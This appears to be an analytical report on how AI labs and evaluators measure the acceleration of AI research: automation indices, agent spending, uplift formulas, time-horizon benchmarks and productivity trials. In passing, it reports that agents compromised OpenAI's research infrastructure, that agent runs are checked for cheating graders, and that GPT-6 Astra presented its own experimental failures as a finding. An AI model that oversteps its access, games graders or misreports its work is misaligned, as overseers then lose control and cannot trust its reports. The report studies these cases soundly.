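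So Claude is grading its own role, and a consistent bias in its judgments would skew the index. Outsiders can't easily check for such a bias. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The share of work that Claude led rose more than 26-fold in six months, from below 1 percent in February 2026. This probably exaggerates how suddenly Claude improved, because a task counts only when Claude can do most of it from a brief instruction. If many tasks were just short of that threshold in February, a moderate improvement would have moved them past it at about the same time. The same could happen again soon, because nearly two thirds of the work is now collaborative, the stage just below Claude-led.

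Still, the index is a better sign of AI speeding up its own development than the share of code AI writes. It covers tasks other than programming and has plenty of room to rise. It also separates supervised from autonomous work, which matters because the work people still have to do limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

Other companies have released less. ABC News quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying in March that for its Grok models "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop". He gave no figure that can be compared with Anthropic's.

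### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has focused on how much its researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

Jeremy Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took this to mean that agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each human day. But an agent-workday is only eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours, summed across all running agents, including subagents that other agents started. If four agents each spend two hours on the same bug and all fail, they still add a full workday to the total.

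Running time also depends on a few very heavy users. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reported that by June, the top 1 percent of the company's staff who used Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. A person can only do this by running many agents in parallel, which leaves less time to check each one.

Spending on agents has risen even more steeply. The first four rows below come from OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described in a blog post also titled *Research acceleration*. The last row comes from OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

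| 2026 | Median researcher's use of agents per day |
|---|---|
| February | near $0 |
| April | about $50 |
| June | about $150 |
| Late August | about $600 |
| November report | $2,400 |

At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI in a 250-day working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day in August, and that by November the top figure was $23,000.

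These are list prices, which an outside customer would pay, so they don't show what the agents cost OpenAI to run. Spending also depends on the price of the model, so if researchers switch to one that costs twice as much, their spending doubles even when they give it the same tasks. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median may not describe someone who designs experiments.

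Even so, a rise from almost nothing to $2,400 within a year is too large to come mainly from prices. It is strong evidence that agents have become part of ordinary work at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of how much they achieve, because staff with nearly free access to agents are likely to use them for things of little value.

### Which parts of research the agents do

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by type, using Epoch AI's classification of AI research. Epoch AI modeled it on O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying all kinds of jobs, and divided AI research into six phases.

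- Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: develop research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: write code and assemble datasets.
- Run: carry out training and tests, and look after hardware and the systems that serve models to users.
- Analyze: study experiments, models, deployments and outside work.
- Communicate: share findings, feedback, status and decisions.

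In January 2026, most of the agents' work was writing code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the work.

That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks for the common view that people still choose the direction of research. OpenAI measured each category in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and planning uses few of them. An agent might produce a million tokens while it watches a training run overnight, and a few hundred when it recommends which of two projects to drop. If researchers began to follow such recommendations, the chart would hardly change, even though they would have handed over one of the most important parts of their work. To detect this change, a regulator would need a count of decisions and a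 record of who made them.

Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is harder to inflate than the amount of code, since agents can easily produce unnecessary code. Several teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. Researchers who no longer ask for help have probably had their problems solved.

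### Experiments and computing power

Experiments are closer to discovery than code is, because researchers learn from them which ideas work. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began tracking this in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex grew.

OpenAI warns that its computing power also grew significantly over this time. Kwa estimates that computing power is now tripling every year. At that rate, a lab would have 5.7 times as much after the 19 months from January 2025 to August 2026. The same researchers could then run 5.7 times as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI. To separate the effect of AI from that of added computing power, a lab would have to publish how many experiments it ran, how much computing power they used and how many people ran them.

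Even that would leave the size and value of the experiments unknown. The number of experiments peaked in a month when OpenAI had restricted work on its most advanced system. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused trial-and-error training of its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it put further restrictions on its new Astra model. In the following week, the computing power used for trial-and-error training of Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

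The number of experiments could also fall while research improved, because an AI system that recognized bad ideas early would let its users learn just as much from fewer experiments. OpenAI's November report classes experiments and lines of code as outputs of research, but they are closer to inputs. More of them may speed up progress or may only use more chips.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

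Kwa has made the most careful attempt to get from code volume to researcher uplift. The calculation divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. It assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest version,

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the fraction of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, output grows by *M*^β. Anthropic's figures give *M* = 8. Kwa takes β to be one half, roughly the middle of the guesses that colleagues found reasonable. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

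Code may be a poor substitute for other research work. If researchers are short of ideas, for example, more code won't help them much. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, this time between coding and other work. Each row of the table assumes that code output rose eightfold and that researchers divide their time as productively as they can.

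| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 times | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which frees many hours for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding. Much of the extra code then comes from extra hours, so AI must have increased the code written per hour by less.

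The formula also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers who had spent half their day on it could only double their other work. So they would need only twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much.

Kwa's result is much more sensitive to β. The uplift is 2 if researchers spent a third of their time on code and 4 if they spent two thirds.

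### Verbose and barely useful code

All of this treats a line of code in 2026 as worth the same as a line in 2024, but AI may need more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 experiment, METR randomly decided which tasks software developers could use AI for. Among the ten developers who completed tasks of both kinds, the AI-assisted work contained an estimated 1.83 times as much added code (between 1.22 and 2.57).

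If Claude's code is wordier by that central factor of 1.83, the real increase is about 4.4 times (8 divided by 1.83). The next table applies the simple formula to each possibility.

| Lines needed for the same job, compared with 2024 | Uplift if coding took a third of the time | Uplift if it took half | Uplift if it took two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.22 times | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
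| 1.83 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2.57 times | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, and the newer models don't seem much more verbose than the ones they replaced, so most of the later jump from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline must have another cause. This argument is reasonable, though Kwa concedes that engineers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

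AI probably also helps more with some code than with other code. Researchers have to work more slowly on large training runs, where a mistake can waste a lot of money, than on throwaway scripts. When Kwa assumes a much smaller speedup for high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Adding the central correction for verbosity lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

A third problem is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen METR staff diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes clearly had value, but Anthropic didn't save four years of labor, because it would never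 have assigned anyone to the job.

The general formula allows for some of this, since it gives each extra line of code less value than the one before. It also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but Kwa points out that they may write more code than is useful simply because working with agents is fun.

Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other work would raise it. If AI made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. An uplift somewhat above 2 seems plausible, but the evidence for it depends on how much time Anthropic's researchers used to spend coding and how much wordier their code has become, which Anthropic could measure but outsiders have to guess.

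By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.8 would make the lab's overall research only about 1.8 times as fast with computing power held fixed. Kwa considers this consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had come well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

### Measuring effort and time instead

Epoch AI has tried to measure software work without relying on line counts. It collected 7,524 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from the development of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models from different companies estimated how long each change would have taken a person, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. The models were given a description of the change and a sample of the code as well as the number of lines, so a long change that involved little work can still get a low estimate. But this method would still credit Claude with four years of labor for the 800 fixes.

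*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that rely less on the volume of work. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of wages. This share should rise as AI systems take over work from people. Another is how researchers divide their time. OpenAI's November report has begun to cover similar topics, with sections on the cost of agents relative to human labor and on where researchers spend their hours.

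Data on time would be especially useful for Kwa's method, because the elasticity could be worked out from the time researchers now spend coding. The elasticity hardly matters at present, but only because Anthropic's eightfold figure happens to be close to the point, at about 7.4-fold growth in code output, where the two opposing effects cancel out almost exactly. If output per contributor reached 32 times the baseline, two doublings from the level of mid-2026, the same formula would give an uplift of 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 9 at an elasticity of 2. A regulator with only code counts would then be unable to tell whether a lab's researchers were less than four times as productive or nine times as productive.

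## How well do AI systems perform research-engineering tasks?

To find out how hard a job an AI system can finish by itself, researchers give it a defined task, leave it alone and compare the result with what skilled people achieve. A lab's totals, such as counts of code, measure only how much AI is doing there. The tests are easier to interpret than these totals, provided the tasks are hard enough that the best systems sometimes fail. In 2026, testers began to run short of tasks that were both that hard and easy to grade.

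### How a test is built

A research-engineering test needs a task, a scoring rule, a budget of time and computing power, and a human baseline, meaning people's results under the same conditions. For example, RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it produces. For the human baseline, 61 experts made a total of 71 eight-hour attempts. A result scores 0 if it is no better than the starting code, 1 if it matches a strong solution prepared in advance, and above 1 if it beats that solution.

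Whether the AI agents or the human experts did better depended on how much time they had. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents, which gained less from the extra time. A claim that AI beats experts at research engineering therefore means little unless it states the time limit.

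OpenAI built two other well-known tests. In MLE-bench (2024), agents attempt 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models, so their results can be compared with those of the original entrants. The best agent at first earned at least a bronze medal in about 17 percent of the competitions. About a year later, the best agents earned medals in more than 40 percent. In PaperBench (2025), agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch and are graded on 8,316 items. The best agent at first scored 21 percent. People with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41 percent on a subset of the papers after 48 hours.

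Agents have improved a great deal since then. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites research showing that agents are now nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on optimization problems close to those at the frontier.

### A training program 52 times as fast

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its models to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude made the training about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

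This score has no fixed maximum, so it could keep rising after Claude passed the human level, which makes the test useful for comparing model generations. But the human figure covers a day's work at most, and someone with a month would probably get well past 4 times, so the result doesn't mean Claude is 13 times as good as an engineer.

The result is also weak evidence of how much faster a lab could train its largest models. If one person can quadruple a program's speed in a working day, the program was very inefficient. Labs have strong reasons to remove that kind of inefficiency from their most expensive training runs, so an AI system could speed those up by much less.

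### Time horizons

Results from different tests are hard to combine because winning a Kaggle medal and reproducing a fifth of a paper have no common unit. METR instead rates every task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether an AI system will succeed. Models from early 2025 completed nearly all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but few that took more than about four hours.

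A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it from more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts.) For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
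2. An agent attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating, such as finding a way to satisfy the automatic grader without doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent completes half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. It completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, so its 80 percent time horizon is 30 minutes.

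By this method, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its results in December, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's creators, discusses the Opus 4.5 figure.

An agent's two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart could rely on the agent for some two-hour jobs and avoid using it for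 others.

The human times may also be longer than a lab's own engineers would need. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires and thinks people who do equivalent work every day would be faster. If a lab's own engineer could do a contractor's two-hour task in 40 minutes, an agent with a two-hour time horizon would replace only 40 minutes of that engineer's work.

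### When the tasks are too easy

A test is saturated when systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them or set an upper limit on what they might be able to do. METR added longer tasks in early 2026, but this helped for only a few months. METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8 and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

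The formula shows why. Suppose a test's longest tasks are 20 jobs that each take people 16 hours, an agent tries each job once, and *k* is 1. The next table gives the agent's time horizon for different numbers of failures.

| Failures on 20 sixteen-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 91 hours |
| 2 | 144 hours |
| 1 | 304 hours |
| 0 | no upper limit |

When an agent fails only one or two tasks, a single failure more or fewer changes the estimate by roughly a factor of two. One task with a faulty grader or one successful cheat would have the same effect. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the success rate keeps falling along the same curve for tasks much longer than any the agent has tried.

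In June 2026, METR ran a new model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model completed some tasks that no public model had completed before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so through testing alone. METR thought the results were consistent with roughly the expected rate of progress, but it needed additional information from Anthropic to support that view.

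METR's later evaluations relied even more on the company. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its employees. METR ran only a few tests itself. In one, called Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of the NanoGPT training contest. Its score has no obvious maximum, so it can still distinguish between models that complete every task in an ordinary test.

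For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) also changed the question, asking whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, and whether using the model would do so now. Test scores can help answer this, but evaluators also need to know how the company does its research.

METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above the public model Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on the speedrun test and what Anthropic had told it. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. In early 2025, METR could have supported such a doubt with a long list of four-hour tasks that the best model failed. Its reasons in September 2026 no longer included a limit on how high the model scored.

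In METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update covers only public models, and the labs' unreleased models may be even further beyond what the tests can measure.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but human baselines for them are very expensive. Having three people each attempt 50 month-long tasks (about 160 working hours per task) would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's full-time work. The attempts can run at the same time, but each still takes a month, and someone has to write and check the tasks first. Extending the longest tasks from 16 to 64 hours would keep the test useful for only 14 more months if time horizons doubled every seven months, as they did in METR's original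 data, and for less time at the faster recent rate.

This kind of saturation makes time horizons less useful as a signpost. A regulator could have set a threshold of eight hours and known roughly when systems crossed it. A one-month threshold would be closer to the point where AI could run whole research projects, but a regulator could not tell from METR's current tasks whether a system had reached it.

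### Choosing experiments

Most of these tests measure engineering skill. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, an ability researchers call research taste. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose a better next step for a research project. But a proposal can look better than it is, so the most convincing test is to run the proposed experiments and see which ones work.

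Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to do this without also testing how well a system writes code. In each run, a "Researcher" describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, the "Coder", writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or an AI model. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

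TasteVal has eight tasks, including choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers beforehand. They also chose problems where the best possible score is far above what experts achieve, which should delay saturation.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and only the best attempt counted. This is a demanding comparison, although the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which they might do in their jobs.

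The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a human expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The true advantage could therefore be small or very large, but the result is good evidence that AI can now match strong researchers at choosing short experiments with quick, clear results. An average AI run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's.

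A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times the computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make a lab's software research about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45). This assumes that the advantage holds for all of the lab's experiments, including ones that use thousands of chips for weeks, and TasteVal doesn't test those.

The trend is less certain than the latest result. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

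Both trends can be correct because the last improvements in a run take the most time. Suppose an expert reaches 90 percent of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the last 10 percent. A model that scores about a tenth higher than the expert at 20 hours matches the expert's final score in half the time, so its multiplier is 2. Slightly better results can therefore look like a large saving in computing power.

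The difference matters for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress. This raised the estimated probability that improvements in research taste alone could cause a runaway acceleration from 51 to 88 percent, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive. It extends a trend from less than a year of results on eight small tasks, and the other measure from the same runs gives no reason to expect faster progress.

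AI does worse when it has to judge research ideas without trying them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals for experiments, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

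A model that disagrees with researchers isn't necessarily wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Still, the two tests fit a common pattern. In TasteVal, a Researcher who has a bad idea finds out within hours and can try another, whereas a lab choosing between two year-long research programs can't find out that quickly whether it chose badly.

### Tasks that researchers hand over

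OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23 percent.

The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen describes the second result as a 75 percent failure rate on complex coding. An agent that monitors a training run can compare clear measurements with their expected values, while serving code has to work inside a large existing system, where a small mistake can slow down every request. An average over all tasks would not show how much writing serving code still depends on people.

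These results also clarify what OpenAI meant when it announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". By OpenAI's definition, people still direct such a system, and it handles clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate. A month later, agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unless someone helped them. An agent can complete some tasks that take days while failing at many that take hours, just as GPT-5 always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others.

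The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the 46 percent refers to delegated tasks. Researchers probably don't delegate tasks that an agent seems certain to fail, so its success rate on all two-to-four-hour tasks in the lab would be lower.

As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. In the next example, a lab has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and every task takes people the same amount of time.

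| | Earlier agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 40% |
| Tasks that researchers delegate | 60 easy | 60 easy, 40 hard |
| Success on delegated tasks | 90% | 73% |

The better agent does more of every kind of work, yet its measured success rate is lower. An agent's success rate can also rise without the agent improving, if researchers learn which tasks suit it or how to write better instructions.

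Part of OpenAI's doubling from 23 to 46 percent could come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. But the company said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, which would be unlikely if researchers had simply become more selective. Most of the improvement probably comes from better agents. To confirm this, the company could pick tasks at random from its researchers' work, give them all to agents and report the success rate, including on tasks nobody would have delegated.

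### Doing Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's regular work, using the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October 2026 round, which scored models on five kinds of work, including planning research projects and graphic design. The agents had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

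Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for changes, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI could do 65 percent of the jobs. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on several AI models but limited the length of their output so strictly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic grader that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed this work. In a lab, the false finding could have influenced the next experiment.

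In the November round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Again, none met the employee standard.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's 46 percent, because OpenAI counted successes among separate tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, while Epoch AI chose the tasks itself and required models to meet its standard in full. Some of Epoch AI's tasks, such as graphic design, also have little to do with building AI. The results show that leading models can do very well on standard benchmarks and still be unable to take over a small research group's routine work.

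The standard makes sudden changes likely, though. A model that improves from meeting 65 percent of the requirements to 95 percent still fails, but after a little more progress the organization can hand over the whole task. This has already happened once at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The share of requirements met would therefore give regulators earlier warning than a count of fully automated tasks.

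### Vague goals and long projects

Testers prefer tasks with clear instructions and a result that a computer can grade, because they can run thousands of attempts cheaply and compare the scores. Much research isn't like that. For example, a manager may ask a researcher why a model has become worse at something, and the researcher has to work out whether the cause is the data, the code or the test itself before trying to fix it.

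METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. This is partly because automatic checks don't measure things like whether anyone else could understand and maintain the code. Defects of this kind have little effect on an automated test score, but they matter to a lab that has to build its next project on the same code.

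Mythos 5 had difficulty with judgment, even though METR couldn't find the limit of its technical skill. It sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Small errors matter more in a long project because later work depends on earlier results. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an undetected mistake in any of them ruins the outcome. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete only 12 percent of such projects. At 99 percent per step, it would complete 82 percent. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only nine percentage points.

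Mistakes do less damage in real projects, because researchers notice many of them and go back to fix them. How much agents can do alone therefore depends on how often they catch their own errors, and short tests with a single final score hardly measure this. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment failed because the model didn't catch its error and mistook missing answers, which it could see, for a discovery.

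## How much more productive does AI make researchers?

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still save a researcher a lot of time. OpenAI found that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of its agents' successes involved human help. A test of the agents alone would count many of those tasks as failures, but an agent still makes researchers more productive if helping it takes less time than doing the work by hand.

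Estimates of uplift at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 ranged from 1.6, given by an outsider who thought the researchers were exaggerating, to 4, given by the researchers themselves. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 1.6 makes AI progress as a whole about 1.2 times as fast, which outsiders would hardly notice, and an uplift of 4 makes it nearly 1.8 times as fast.

### The 2025 trial

People who use AI for a task don't find out how long it would have taken them without it. An experiment can estimate the difference by deciding at random when they may use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve.

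The developers worked on mature projects they had known for five years on average. They chose tasks from their own to-do lists, split large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each piece would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of the 246 tasks. When developers could use AI, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in.

Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when METR allowed them to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developer typically thought it had taken about 80.

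The slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity in 2026. Models are much better now, the developers had only moderate experience with AI, and they knew their own code so well that AI could help them less. The gap between what they believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because every poll of lab staff also relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. But the gap comes from 16 people using early tools, so it can't be used as a standard correction for later polls.

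### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The next table compares its reported results (METR, 2026) with those of the first trial. The last column converts the change in time into a change in speed.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
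| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| Ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

METR doesn't trust the new figures because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed out of the study. More developers than before said they would not do half their work without AI, even for pay. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

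Of the developers who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared that to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold a few tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10 percent of the time on 14 of them and 80 percent on the other six. Across all 20 tasks, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 27.6, a saving of 31 percent. If the developer withholds those six tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 10 percent.

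METR's study had other problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their hours, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of times does not measure.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25 percent. Developers can apparently predict to some extent where AI will help, which makes it more likely that the tasks they withheld were ones with large gains.

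METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. A regulator could treat the results as a rough minimum, but that minimum is close to zero. The study design will also work less well as AI improves, because more people will refuse to work without it.

### Asking people about value instead of speed

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

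The two answers differ because AI changes which tasks people do. In the next example, a researcher works 40 hours a week and builds interactive dashboards only because AI makes them quick. A dashboard is worth a fifth as much as an analysis.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per analysis | 8 | 6 |
| Hours per dashboard | 12 | 1 |
| Work done in a week | 5 analyses | 6 analyses, 4 dashboards |
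| Value of the week's work, in analyses | 5 | 6.8 |

The week's work is worth 1.36 times as much as before. But it would have taken 96 hours without AI, which suggests that AI made the researcher 2.4 times as fast. The five analyses that the researcher used to do now take 30 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.33. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys think about the tasks they do now, which gives the highest of the three figures.

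Asking about value still leaves some errors. The three value questions should have produced similar answers, but METR found clear differences that it could not fully explain. The median respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that measured a slowdown. The respondents could have been right, because they were not the people in the trial and value is not the same as speed, but the trial gives some reason to doubt their estimate.

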